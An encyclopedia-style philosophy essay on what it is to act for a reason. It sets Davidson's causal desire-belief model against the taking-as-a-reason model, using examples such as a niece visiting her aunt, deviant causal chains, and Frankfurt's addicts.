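# Acting for a reason: the desire-belief model and the taking-as-a-reason model

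## Having a reason and acting for it

To act for a reason is to do something on the basis of that reason, not merely to have the reason while acting because of something else. Philosophers have argued about what this basis consists in since the 1950s, especially since 1963, when the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person's reasons cause their actions. On the desire-belief model, which descends from his paper, someone acts for a reason when a desire and a belief that together make sense of the action cause it in the right way. On the taking-as-a-reason model, which T. M. Scanlon and others developed, the agent must take some consideration as counting in favour of the action. Since 2015 philosophers have asked the same question about machines, beginning with autonomous weapons.

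Ana visits her aunt in hospital. She wants to comfort her aunt and believes that a visit will do so. She also knows that the visit may secure an inheritance, and she would be glad of the money. Suppose she goes only to comfort her aunt. What makes comforting her aunt, rather than the inheritance, her reason for going?

Ana's behaviour does not show which reason she acted for, since a niece who came for the money would catch the same bus and sit by the same bed. A list of what Ana wants and believes does not show it either, because the list would include both wants and both beliefs whichever reason she acted for. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru describes a case with the same structure. Amelie has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but she travels only to meet Carol. Some relation must hold between her trip and the first reason that does not hold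 between her trip and the second. Capraru calls this relation, whatever it turns out to be, the reason selector. The demand that a theory specify the reason selector has become known as Davidson's Challenge.

Some philosophers answer the challenge with conditionals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*. On their view, Mary eats the asparagus for her health if she would have eaten it even had it tasted bad, and would have left it had it been unhealthy. Likewise, Ana went to comfort her aunt if she would have gone even had she stood to gain no money, and would have stayed at home had the visit been unable to comfort anyone. But people can have reserve motives. Suppose Ana went to comfort her aunt, but would have gone for the money if the visit could not have comforted anyone. Then she fails this test, although comfort is why she went. The conditionals are good evidence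 about her reason, but they don't seem to be what makes it her reason.

### Three kinds of reason

Theories of action have to distinguish three senses of "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action. A consideration is something an agent can think is true and weigh, such as "it is going to rain". A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, whether good or bad. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why the action happened, including causes the agent does not know about.

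Motivating, normative and explanatory reasons can all differ in a single case. Suppose Ana decides to visit her aunt on Tuesday because she thinks nobody else is coming that day. Her motivating reason is that nobody else is coming, but this is false, since a cousin will be there all afternoon. Ana has not heard that on Wednesday the doctors will move her aunt to a hospital two hundred miles away. This fact favours going on Tuesday, so it is a normative reason, but it plays no part in her choice. The fact that she misread the cousin's message helps explain her choice, but she did not weigh that fact, and it does not favour going on Tuesday.

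The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona in the light of her supposed infidelity. That supposed infidelity is his motivating reason. Desdemona has been faithful, so there is no fact of infidelity to favour killing her, even supposing infidelity could ever favour murder. His belief that she is unfaithful explains the killing, but he reasons from what he thinks Desdemona has done, not from facts about his own beliefs.

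Some explanatory reasons are even further from the agent's thinking. In an example from the philosopher Sandis, the smell of bread may draw a passer-by into a bakery without being the passer-by's reason for buying a loaf. Likewise, an advertisement showing handsome people on a yacht may lead a customer to buy a bottle of rum, though the customer's own reason is that the rum is supposed to be good.

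Many writers use "motivating" and "explanatory" interchangeably. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, accepts this usage for convenience but points out that it leaves no room for what the agent takes to justify the act. Davidson asked in 1963 how a reason relates to an action when it explains the action by giving the agent's own reason. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, thinks Davidson's answer has made it harder to see what place the agent's own reasons have in the explanation.

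Ana's case is about motivating reasons, not about whether one of her reasons is good and the other bad. The visit will comfort her aunt, which counts in favour of going. Arguably, the inheritance does too, since money is useful. She might have two good normative reasons and still act on only one.

### Attitudes, contents and intentional action

Both models describe Ana using propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a content that can be true or false. Believing, hoping and fearing that it will rain are different attitudes to the same content. Ana believes that the visit will comfort her aunt, and she wants it to be the case that her aunt has some comfort.

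The difference between an attitude and its content has produced a long argument over which of them deserves the name "reason". Cunningham (2021), in *The matter of motivating reasons*, gives the case of Cassidy, who has promised to meet an acquaintance for dinner and intends to go, without much inclination, because she promised. On one view her motivating reason is a pair of mental states, her belief that she promised and a favourable attitude towards keeping promises. On the other it is the consideration that she promised, and the mental states merely enable this consideration to move her. Cunningham argues that the disagreement looks verbal. Both parties accept that Cassidy treats her promise as a reason, that some mental states of hers underlie this treating, and that these states cause her intention. They then differ over which item the phrase "her reason" picks out. (He goes on to extract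 real theses about rationality from the usual arguments for the mental-state view, and to reject them.)

Cunningham's story of Cassidy does not remove the dispute between the desire-belief model and the taking-as-a-reason model. Cunningham assumes that a belief and a favourable attitude are enough to underlie Cassidy's treating the promise as a reason, but whether a desire and a belief can underlie this is one of the main points on which the two models disagree.

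An intentional action is, roughly, something a person does on purpose, rather than something that merely happens to them or an effect they did not mean to bring about. If someone tickles a sleeper and the sleeper's arm goes up, the sleeper has not raised it intentionally. The same behaviour can be intentional under one description and not under another. Suppose Ana intentionally pulls a chair up to the bed and, without meaning to, wakes the patient behind the curtain. On Davidson's view, these are two descriptions of one action, which is intentional only under the first. A person's reason for an action also applies to it under some descriptions and not others, so we cannot answer "why did she do it?" until we know which description is meant.

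Many philosophers hold that acting intentionally is the same as acting for a reason, so a theory of one often serves as a theory of the other. A hard case for this view is a man who shouts at a broken washing machine. He does so on purpose, but it is not clear that he sees anything in favour of shouting.

### The two models

The desire-belief model requires that a desire and a belief make sense of the action and cause it in the right way. Typically, they make sense of it because the agent wants some end and believes that the action will serve it. Ana has two such pairs. She wants her aunt comforted and believes that a visit will comfort her, and she wants the inheritance and believes that a visit may secure it. Each pair makes sense of the visit, so the investigator has to find out which one caused it. Ana need not have deliberated, which Schlosser counts as an advantage of the model because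 people often act for reasons without deliberating. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases where the desire and belief cause the action by a fluke. If wanting the money had so flustered Ana that she got off at the wrong stop and wandered into the hospital, her desire and belief would have caused her arrival, but she would not have come for the money.

On the taking-as-a-reason model, Ana's reason for going depends on how she regards the considerations before her. She knows that the visit may secure an inheritance, and she would like the money, but she may give that thought no weight in favour of going. She does take the fact that the visit will comfort her aunt to count in favour of it. The investigator has to identify this reason-taking, the state or disposition of taking a consideration as a reason, and its part in bringing her to the ward. Accounts differ over what reason-taking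 consists in. For Scanlon, it is a judgment that the consideration counts in favour of the act. Mark Schroeder explains it through desire and the way certain considerations strike the agent, and Schlosser explains it largely through a disposition to offer the consideration when someone asks for a justification. As Schlosser puts it, "we usually reason with reasons, not about them", and none of these accounts requires Ana to say to herself that one thing favours another.

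Both models are about causes, but they disagree over what has to do the causing. Schlosser regards the causal part of the desire-belief model as a strength and wants to keep it. The models do not exclude each other outright. A defender of desires can say that to desire an end just is to see it as desirable, so anyone who acts on a desire already takes something as a reason. Schlosser objects that in ordinary life people desire things they see no good in.

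Both models imply that Ana, in the case as described, goes to comfort her aunt, but their implications differ if one detail changes. Suppose she thinks it shabby to visit the sick for money. She gives the inheritance no weight and sincerely says that she is going to comfort her aunt, but her wish for the money causes her to go. According to the desire-belief model, she goes for the money, provided that the wish and the matching belief caused the visit in the right way. One version of the rival model requires that taking something as a reason itself move the agent. On that version, the money explains her visit but is not her reason. Comforting her aunt is not her reason either, because taking it as one did not move her. Schlosser similarly concludes that unconscious influences in general can cause an action, and in some cases even make it look rational, without being anything in light of which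 the agent acts.

Many people would side with the desire-belief model here and say that Ana visited for the money and fooled herself. A defender of the taking-as-a-reason model can fairly reply that, if so, she did take the money as a reason and hid the fact from herself. But the defender must then explain how Ana can take the money as a reason when everything she would sincerely say contradicts it, and how this hidden state differs from simply wanting the money and believing that a visit will help her get it.

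Capraru discusses two other answers to Davidson's Challenge that do without causes. Carl Ginet holds that the intention accompanying an act determines which reason the agent acts for, so Ana goes for her aunt's sake because she intends to comfort her by this visit. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to purpose, which they think cannot be explained through causes. Capraru concedes that both answers meet the original challenge, but asks why people so regularly do what they have reason to do if reasons cause nothing.

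### Two questions that lie close by

The question of what reasons there are concerns normative reasons and has its own literature. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, describes subjectivists, who think that people have reason to do only what they want to do, and internal reasons theorists, who think that people have reason to do only what they could be motivated to do by thinking about doing it. These philosophers disagree with their opponents about whether her aunt's loneliness would still be a reason for Ana to visit if Ana did not care about her at all. But answering that question would not settle which reason the actual Ana, who does care, acted for when she got on the bus.

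Some normative reasons may even be impossible to act on. In Schroeder's example, Nate loves successful surprise parties, and one is waiting for him at home. That seems to be a reason for him to go home, but he cannot act on it, because knowing about the party would spoil the surprise. A view on one of the two questions can also be combined with any view on the other. Schroeder, for example, bases normative reasons on desires but still offers an account of what it is to take a consideration as a reason.

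The other related question is whether moral judgment always motivates. People who think it does hold that Ana cannot sincerely judge that she morally ought to visit without feeling some pull towards going, while their opponents think she can. That dispute is about what follows from a judgment, whereas to ask about acting for a reason is to start with an action and look back to the agent's reason for it. Taking something as a reason is also much weaker than judging that one ought to act, since a person can see something in favour of each of five incompatible plans.

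The causal theory depends less on the motivating power of judgment than it may seem to. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) holds that the reason with the most causal strength need not be the one that the agent thinks provides the best grounds, so reasons can be causes even if people sometimes act against their better judgment (akrasia). *Akrasia, reasons, and causes* goes further, keeping the causal theory but rejecting Davidson's principle that whoever judges one option better is more strongly motivated to take it.

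### Praise, blame and explanation

People care about Ana's reason because their opinion of her depends on it. If she came to comfort her aunt, she deserves credit for the visit. If she came for the money, she has still done a kind thing, since her aunt is no less comforted, but she deserves no credit for it. Philosophers would say that her visit then lacks moral worth. On one influential view, an action has moral worth only if the agent acts for the very reasons that make it right. Blame can also depend on the agent's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, but she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, so she may be corrupt even if the policy is right.

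Knowing the consideration on which someone acts may not be enough to judge the moral worth of the act. In an example from Julia Markovits, a man runs into a burning house because he can help the child inside escape, and he wants to help the child because he expects a reward. Ana might similarly visit her aunt because the visit will comfort her, and want to comfort her because she expects this to make her aunt generous. Some philosophers say that such people lack the right desire, a concern for the child or the aunt for her own sake. Others say that they lack a kind of knowledge, either of the fact as the reason it is or of how to treat it as a reason. This disagreement roughly parallels the one between the two models, so a theory of acting for a reason is likely to come with a view of moral worth.

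The answer also matters for understanding what Ana did and predicting what she will do next. She had a financial motive in both versions of the story, but it explains her visit only if she acted on it. Suppose her aunt signs a will on Friday that leaves everything to the cousin. Ana then loses her reason to come on Saturday if she had been visiting for the money, but not if she had been visiting to give comfort.

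## Davidson's account: reasons as causes, 1963 to 1978

When Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes, many philosophers were convinced that they could not be. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On the view then common, even this "because" did not mean that the decision caused the kneeling. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, traces the consensus to Gilbert Ryle and to Ludwig Wittgenstein and his followers, and points out that it was exceptional. Since at least Descartes, the received view had been that an act of will causes the body to move.

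### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe was prominent among those followers. In *Intention* (1957), she defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. If someone asks Ana why she is getting on the hospital bus, she can say "to comfort my aunt", so the question applies and she is getting on the bus intentionally.

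The question does not apply if Ana did not know she was doing the thing, as when she wakes the patient behind the curtain. It also does not apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk people sometimes make as they fall asleep, or when the answer gives only a cause. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" explains what happened, but being startled was not the speaker's reason for doing it. Anscombe called such causes mental causes. The question still applies if the answer is "for no particular reason", just as "How much money do you have in your pocket?" still applies if the answer is "None". Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, infers that for Anscombe a person can act intentionally without acting for a reason.

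Anscombe thought that philosophers had confused motives with mental causes. Suppose a man kills someone who killed his brother. She argued that the brother's death is his reason because he thinks of it as a harm and of the killing as harm in return. A mental cause, such as a sudden noise, need not involve any thought of good or harm. When we say that a man's love of truth "caused" him to speak out, she took us to mean "He did this in that he loved the truth", which interprets his action rather than identifying what produced it.

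Her best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down to pump water into a house's supply, when the water is poisonous. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains, each answer to "Why?" gives a further description of the same action. He is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and pumping water because he is replenishing the supply. If he means to kill the people in the house, the answers go on to include the poisoning. But suppose he knows about the poison and says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this kind of answer does not make the poisoning intentional, though she also asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by what they say.

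On Singh's reading, Anscombe thought a reason is part of the action itself. Ana's visit is for her aunt's comfort because Ana, in visiting, understands herself as comforting her aunt. It seems to follow that Ana cannot be wrong about her reason. Anscombe denied that psychoanalysis could show people a reason they had all along without knowing it. So if Ana sincerely believes she is visiting to give comfort, but a wish for the money makes her go to the hospital, Anscombe would have to say the wish is at most a mental cause.

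Other writers had their own arguments against treating reasons as causes. Wittgenstein had suggested that we learn about causes by induction from repeated observation, whereas Ana does not need to study her past bus journeys to know why she is making this one. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a reason is not distinct in this way from the action it explains. Stuart Hampshire thought that philosophers ought to find the connection between reasons and actions "altogether mysterious".

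### Primary reasons

Davidson learned about this work partly from Daniel Bennett, a student whose dissertation he supervised. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson accepted much of what Anscombe had said. He agreed that a reason explains an action only if it shows us something the agent saw, or thought he saw, in the action. He also agreed that an action can be intentional under one description but not another.

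According to Davidson, anyone who acts for a reason has a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. "Pro attitude" is his term for any attitude of favouring a kind of action, including wants, urges, moral views and loyalties, whether lifelong or momentary. He called the attitude and belief together the primary reason. If Ana goes for her aunt's sake, her primary reason is her pro attitude towards comforting her aunt and her belief that this visit will do so. We seldom need to mention both. If Ana says "It will cheer her up", she states only the belief, but listeners can infer that she wants to cheer her aunt up.

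Davidson's main example is a man who comes home and flips a switch. In doing so, he turns on the light, illuminates the room, and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that the man has done one thing, which has four descriptions. His reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light. That was not his reason for alerting the prowler, even though flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same action. So a reason explains an action only under some descriptions.

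Davidson therefore ties each reason to a description. He defines a primary reason for an action A under a description d as the agent's pro attitude towards actions with a certain property, together with the agent's belief that A, under d, has that property. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, thinks that examples like this one are Davidson's main support for the definition. The man wanted to turn on the light and knew that the switch would do it, but he did not want to alert a prowler or know that he was doing so. It is hard to see what else could make turning on the light intentional but not alerting the prowler.

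The attitude also has to be general. Any of countless flips of the switch would satisfy a man who wants to turn on the light, so he does not want one particular flip, at an exact moment and with a certain finger. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, explains that a desire directed at one particular event could not exist until that event was under way, so it could not have helped to cause it. A desire for an event of some kind can exist beforehand, even if no such event ever happens.

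A primary reason always justifies the action in what Davidson called a "somewhat anaemic" sense: from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for the action. But the money also justified Ana's visit in this sense.

### Why the "because" should be causal

Ana has two primary reasons for her visit, one about comfort and one about the money, but she may have gone only because of the first. Davidson's main argument is that we can understand how she could have both reasons and act on only one if we take "because" to mean that the first reason caused the visit and the second did not. We are used to cases in which either of two things could have caused an event but only one did. For example, two loose tiles may hang over a parked car, but only the one that fell caused the dent.

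Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a pattern, which lets us see what the agent was doing. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. When we learn that he was signalling, we understand the movement. Davidson agreed, but said that this does not tell us how the explanation works. Suppose that the driver is approaching a turn, knows he ought to signal and knows how to, and then raises his arm. All of that could be true even if he raised it to wave to a friend. To exclude this, we have to add that he raised it because he wanted to signal, but "because" is the word we wanted to explain. The same problem arises with Ana, who fits both the pattern of a kind niece and the pattern of a niece hoping to inherit.

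Davidson's argument depends on the lack of a better account. He wrote that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", the best argument for a causal scheme is that it alone promises to explain the connection between reasons and actions. An opponent could therefore answer him by supplying an alternative, as Ginet later tried to do with the intention that accompanies an action. But anyone who denies that the relation is causal has to say what else the "because" means, and in 1963 Davidson's opponents had little to offer beyond patterns that fit both of Ana's reasons equally well.

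Even if the argument succeeds, it may establish less than Davidson wanted. Alvarez distinguishes the claim that explanations by reasons are causal explanations from the claim that reasons are mental states that cause actions. Someone who thinks Cassidy's reason for going to dinner is her promise, not her belief that she promised, rejects the second claim but can still accept the first. On this view, Ana's reason is that the visit will comfort her aunt, and we appeal to causation only when we ask why this consideration, rather than the money, explains her going.

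### Replies to the objections

Davidson spent nearly half of the paper on objections. One is that reasons and actions are connected logically, whereas causes and effects are connected only as a matter of fact. He replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, and that we can describe any cause in terms of its effect. Suppose that A caused B. Then "the cause of B caused B" is trivially true, but A still caused B. We also often describe an event by its cause. For example, we can say that an injured man was burned without denying that fire caused the injury.

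A more careful version of this objection is that wanting to turn on the light just means being disposed to do whatever one believes will turn it on. In that case, a desire would explain an action only in the way that sugar's solubility explains its dissolving. Davidson thought even this would be informative. But he also denied that we can define desires by the actions they explain, because they show themselves in other ways. If Ana wants her aunt to have some comfort, she will also feel uneasy on evenings when nobody visits.

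Another objection is that desires and beliefs are states, while causes have to be events. Davidson pointed out that we often give states as causes, as when we say that a plate broke because it had a crack. There is usually an event as well, such as the driver noticing that his turn is coming up or Ana hearing that her aunt is in hospital.

The hardest objection concerns laws. Following Hume, many philosophers thought that one event causes another only if events like the first are regularly followed by events like the second. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré argued that explanations by reasons imply no such regularity. If a man hands over his wallet because someone threatened him, it does not follow that he would do it again in the same circumstances.

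Davidson accepted that no strict law links reasons to actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* quotes his later example of a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette, and generally will if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides this one. We cannot tell in advance whether another desire will override it, though we can tell whether a falling body is in a vacuum. But Davidson denied that a causal claim needs a law stated in the same terms. Suppose that page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane and page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the catastrophe it caused. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. A causal claim requires only that some law covers the two events under some description. The law that covers Ana's desire and her visit may mention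 only what happens in her brain and muscles.

This reply commits Davidson to the view that a desire is also physical. He developed this view in 1970 as anomalous monism, which holds that every mental event is a physical event, though no strict laws use psychological terms.

Davidson also answered the argument from self-knowledge. He agreed that people usually know their own reasons without evidence, but he thought that they can be mistaken. A man who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be wrong about which motive made him do it. Davidson also held that knowing a cause does not always require induction, because a single case is often enough to persuade us of a causal connection. Someone who sees a rock break a window can be certain that the rock broke it without knowing a law that would have predicted it.

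### A critic of the causal claim

Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, objects that the causal claim doesn't explain how we determine which reasons we act for. This seems true as far as it goes. To find out why Ana visited, we ask her, see whether she keeps coming after the will has gone against her, and consider what sort of person she is. We don't examine a causal process in her brain. If we then say that the desire to give comfort caused the visit, we seem only to be restating what we had already concluded.

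A causalist can reply that Davidson wanted to say what we learn when we learn someone's reason, not how we learn it. Doctors diagnosed infections by their symptoms before anyone had seen the bacteria that caused them. The possibility of error also favours the causalist. If Ana can sincerely give the wrong reason, something other than what she says must make one reason the right one, and a difference in causes is a natural candidate. Anscombe could resist this argument only by denying that Ana can make such a mistake, but most people think they have seen someone make one.

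Hutto's other objection, which I find stronger, is that Davidson's anomalous monism does not explain how reasons and actions are connected. If strict laws apply to Ana's desire only under a physical description, then the fact that it is a desire to comfort her aunt may seem to make no difference to what happens. Davidson can answer that causation holds between events however we describe them, so if the desire is a brain event that caused the visit, the desire caused the visit. But explanation depends on the description. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Jack's walking in the room" and "Jack's stomping in the room" may pick out the same event, which woke Jill, but only the description as stomping explains why she woke. We want to know whether Ana's desire moved her as a desire for her aunt's comfort, not just whether it moved her under some description. This is a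 problem for Davidson's theory of mind, however, and a causalist who rejects that theory could keep the argument about the "because".

### Deviant causal chains

Speaks stresses that the 1963 paper gives only necessary conditions for acting for a reason. Davidson did not claim that a desire and belief that make sense of an action and cause it are always the agent's reason. He hoped that someone would add the conditions needed for a sufficient account, but by 1973, in "Freedom to Act", he had given up this hope because of deviant causal chains. In these cases the right desire and belief cause the right movement or result, but in such a way that the agent did not bring it about for a reason.

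Davidson takes one example from Bennett. A man tries to shoot someone and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man wanted the victim dead and believed that firing would kill him. This desire and belief led to the death, yet it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally.

In Davidson's own example, the causal chain goes wrong before the agent does anything. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. He did not choose to let go, and he did not do so intentionally. Brewer says that the reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant here. The climber's thoughts favour letting go, but they loosen his grip by frightening him, and a thought that favoured holding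 on might have frightened him just as much.

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about roughly as the agent's practical reasoning lays down. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun and that the bullet would hit the victim, and his reasoning did not include the pigs. The proposal handles this case fairly well, though "roughly" leaves it unclear whether a bullet that bounced off a gatepost on its way to the victim would match his reasoning closely enough. It does not handle the case of the climber, who thought that loosening his hold would rid him of the weight, as it did. In his case, the problem is how his thoughts caused his hand to loosen, a step that people do not normally plan.

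Requiring that the want and belief first give the climber a desire to loosen his hold would not help. Davidson pointed out that we would still have to ask how they produced this desire and how it then caused his hand to open. The new desire could unnerve him as easily as the original want did.

Speaks describes a more promising proposal, on which a desire and belief cause a basic action in the right way only if they continue to guide the movement. A basic action, such as opening a hand, is one that a person does not do by doing something else. The climber's thoughts start his fingers slipping but then have no further control over them. If the rope had snagged on his glove, he would not have shaken it free. Ana, by contrast, would have found another route if her bus had broken down.

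This seems to pick out what is missing in the climber's case, but "guide" is hard to explain. A click of the fingers is over too quickly for anyone to correct it. If we say that the person would have corrected it given more time, we have to say what sort of correction counts. The body adjusts the pupils precisely to the light, but nobody does this for a reason. So the guidance must come from the agent's desire and belief in the way that is typical of action, which is close to the phrase we were trying to replace.

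Another way to exclude the climber is to require awareness. Hunter observes that the climber does not know of letting go as something he is doing, and asks why Davidson did not simply say so. On Hunter's reading, Davidson agreed with Anscombe that people who act intentionally must have a belief about the very action they are performing. But they need not be aware of everything they do intentionally. Davidson gives the example of a man who writes heavily on a page to make ten carbon copies. The man has no confidence that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. As Hunter recognises, awareness also does little to distinguish one reason from another. Ana knows that she is visiting her aunt whether she goes for comfort or for money.

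Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, notes that in cases like the climber's the immediate cause is the agent's awareness of what he is thinking of doing. But excluding every action caused by a person's reaction to their own thoughts would exclude too much. A swimmer may be so thrilled by the idea of diving that she dives, and she still does it on purpose.

Singh reports that some recent causalists appeal to dispositions. One could say that the climber's hand opened because he was disposed to lose his grip when frightened, whereas acting for his reasons would require it to open because he was disposed to do what they supported. This sounds right, but a critic will ask how exercising the second disposition differs from simply acting for those reasons.

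Davidson doubted that we could state all the conditions under which a desire and belief cause an action in the right way, because that would give us a law about when people act. Paul Churchland had suggested such a law: people do something if they want some end, believe that doing it is the best way to achieve that end, have no overriding want, and are able to do it and know how. Davidson objected that we can tell which want is overriding only by seeing which one the person acts on. He added that a person might have the want and the belief but fail to put them together. He did not expect anyone to repair the proposal, since he thought that there were no strict laws in psychological terms.

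In later work that Singh quotes, Anscombe drew the stronger conclusion that any causal connection would be a wrong one, because after finding it we could still ask whether the person acted for the sake of the end. She thought her own view avoided the problem, since it leaves no gap between reason and action in which a causal chain could go wrong. Singh notes, however, that Sarah Paul argues that views like Anscombe's face a similar problem.

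Davidson's climber example shows that a desire and belief can cause a movement without being the agent's reason for it. It doesn't show that they can be the agent's reason without causing the movement. Davidson's argument about two reasons requires only that a desire and belief cause an action whenever they are the agent's reason for it, and the example is consistent with that.

Even so, the cases make the theory less appealing. Davidson criticised his opponents for leaving the "because" unexplained, but he explained it as causation "in the right way" and could not say which way that was. Speaks mentions a modest defence that compares action with perception. I see a tree only if the tree causes my experience in the right way, and perhaps philosophers can leave it to scientists to describe that way. The comparison is reasonable, but it means that the theory alone cannot settle hard cases,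 such as a version of Ana's case in which her wish for money influences her without her knowledge.

### Desire as a kind of judgment

In "Intending" (1978), Davidson changed his account of the attitudes themselves. He began with someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything about it. In 1963 he had held that the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" does not refer to any state or event, and only helps to redescribe what James did. But the person who never starts on the squirrel house has done nothing that could be redescribed, so the intention must be a state of that person. Davidson saw no reason to deny that people are in the same state when they do act.

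To find out what this state is, Davidson asked how a desire could serve as a premise in reasoning. Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. The cook's belief supplies one premise, that adding sage will improve the taste. The other premise must express the desire, and Davidson thought the natural way to do this is with an evaluation, such as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew". "I want to improve the taste" would not work, because it only describes the desire. He concluded that value judgments can express all pro attitudes.

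These judgments cannot be unconditional. Suppose I hold that any act of eating something sweet is desirable and that any act of eating something poisonous is undesirable. If someone offers me a poisonous sweet, I must conclude that eating it is both desirable and undesirable. Davidson avoids the contradiction by treating a desire as a prima facie judgment that an action is desirable in so far as it has a certain feature. To act, a person also needs what he called an all-out judgment that this action is desirable, given everything the person takes into account. An intention is an all-out judgment about one's own future actions, given what one believes will happen. I may want to go to London next week, and so judge the trip desirable in some respect, but not intend to go because it would interfere with things I want more.

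Davidson thereby conceded that an account of intentional action needs more than a desire and a belief. He admitted that the all-out judgment was a new element and that he could not treat intending as a form of wanting. The change also brings him closer to the taking-as-a-reason model. If Ana's desire to comfort her aunt amounts to judging the visit desirable in so far as it gives comfort, she already takes the comfort to count in favour of going.

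Davidson limited this concession in a footnote, where he said he did not insist on the word "judgment". Someone who wants something sweet need not judge that it would be good to eat it, and perhaps only holds that eating it has some positive characteristic. This more or less fits a case from his 1963 paper, in which a man longs all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes, even as he gives in, that it would be worth doing. The man might think there is something to be said for drinking the paint and far more against it. But he may see nothing good in it, since people can arguably desire things they see no good in.

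The new judgments do not replace the causal condition either. Ana can judge the visit desirable in so far as it comforts her aunt, and in so far as it may bring her money. Her all-out judgment that this visit is desirable is the same whichever of those two judgments led her to it. Davidson therefore still required her reasons to cause her action in the right way, and he called the resulting account of acting with an intention "incomplete and unsatisfactory".

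## Desires without apparent value, 1970 to 1993

Ana sees something good both in comforting her aunt and in having the money. The desire-belief model does not obviously require her to, since in 1963 Davidson assumed that any desire with a matching belief makes at least some sense of an action. Between 1970 and 1993, the American philosophers Thomas Nagel, Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and Warren Quinn described desires that fit the model less easily.

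### Desires that come from seeing a reason

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel distinguished motivated from unmotivated desires. Hunger is unmotivated. A lack of food causes it, but people do not become hungry for a reason. When someone finds nothing to eat in the fridge and decides to go shopping, their desire to shop is motivated, because they have it for a reason.

Nagel wanted to explain how people can act for the sake of their own future or for other people. Defenders of the desire-belief model think that beliefs alone cannot move anyone, so a prudent or altruistic person must have a present desire connected to the act's goal. Otherwise there would have to be what Nagel called "motivational action at a distance, over time or between persons" (quoted in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*). Nagel replied that a woman's belief that saving money will make her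 happier next year can move her to save now. We can then say she wants to be happy next year, but we say so because the belief moved her.

Suppose Ana is tired and does not want to go out. She remembers that her aunt will be alone on Tuesday, decides that this is a reason to visit her, and now wants to go. On a modest reading of Nagel, this new desire helps to cause the visit, but Ana has it only because she has already seen a reason to go. Davidson could accept this, since his definition of a primary reason leaves open where the pro attitude comes from. He would only have to admit that the desire and belief are the last part of a longer explanation. On a stronger reading, "Ana wants to go" means only that the thought of her aunt being alone moves her. Her desire is then not a further state that could cause the visit, and the causal part of the model is false.

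A defender can answer that Ana would have stayed on the sofa despite the thought if she had not already cared about her aunt. The new desire would then come from an old one, as the desire to shop comes from hunger. This is plausible for Ana but harder to assess for Cassidy, who has little inclination to go to dinner but goes because she promised. We can credit her with a standing desire to keep promises, but we need some evidence for it besides the fact that she keeps them.

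Some critics think that even the hungry shopper is a problem for the model. Someone who wants food and knows that the shop sells it, but feels no pull towards the shop, seems irrational. This suggests that when motivation passes from an end to a means, the person is already responding to a reason.

### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt published "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" in 1971, and Watson (1982) reprinted it in *Free Will*. Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires move them. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them, though he has no wish to take the drug. Someone has a second-order volition if he also wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt called creatures without second-order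 volitions wantons, and counted young children and other animals among them.

Frankfurt imagined three addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to win. The wanton addict does not care which desire wins, though he may think carefully about how to get the drug. The willing addict wants the craving to move him. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, if a desire to abstain took over, he would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back. Frankfurt held that the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him even if he wanted it not to, but that he takes the drug of his own free will.

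On the desire-belief model, all these addicts can act for the same reason. Each wants the drug, believes that a certain act will provide it, and acts because of this desire and belief. Nothing goes wrong in how the desire and belief cause the act, unlike in Davidson's climber example. But the willing addict sides with his craving, while the wanton takes no side. The willing addict therefore threatens the assumption that we can describe everything important about how a person is related to a motive by citing a desire, a belief and a causal route.

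It is less clear that these cases threaten the desire-belief model as an account of acting for a reason, since Frankfurt was writing about freedom. A defender can say that the unwilling addict takes the drug for a reason, to satisfy his craving, and that his struggle against the craving matters to whether he is free and how much we should blame him. Frankfurt also adds another desire to the wanton's psychology, which a defender could accept while still explaining action by desires and beliefs alone.

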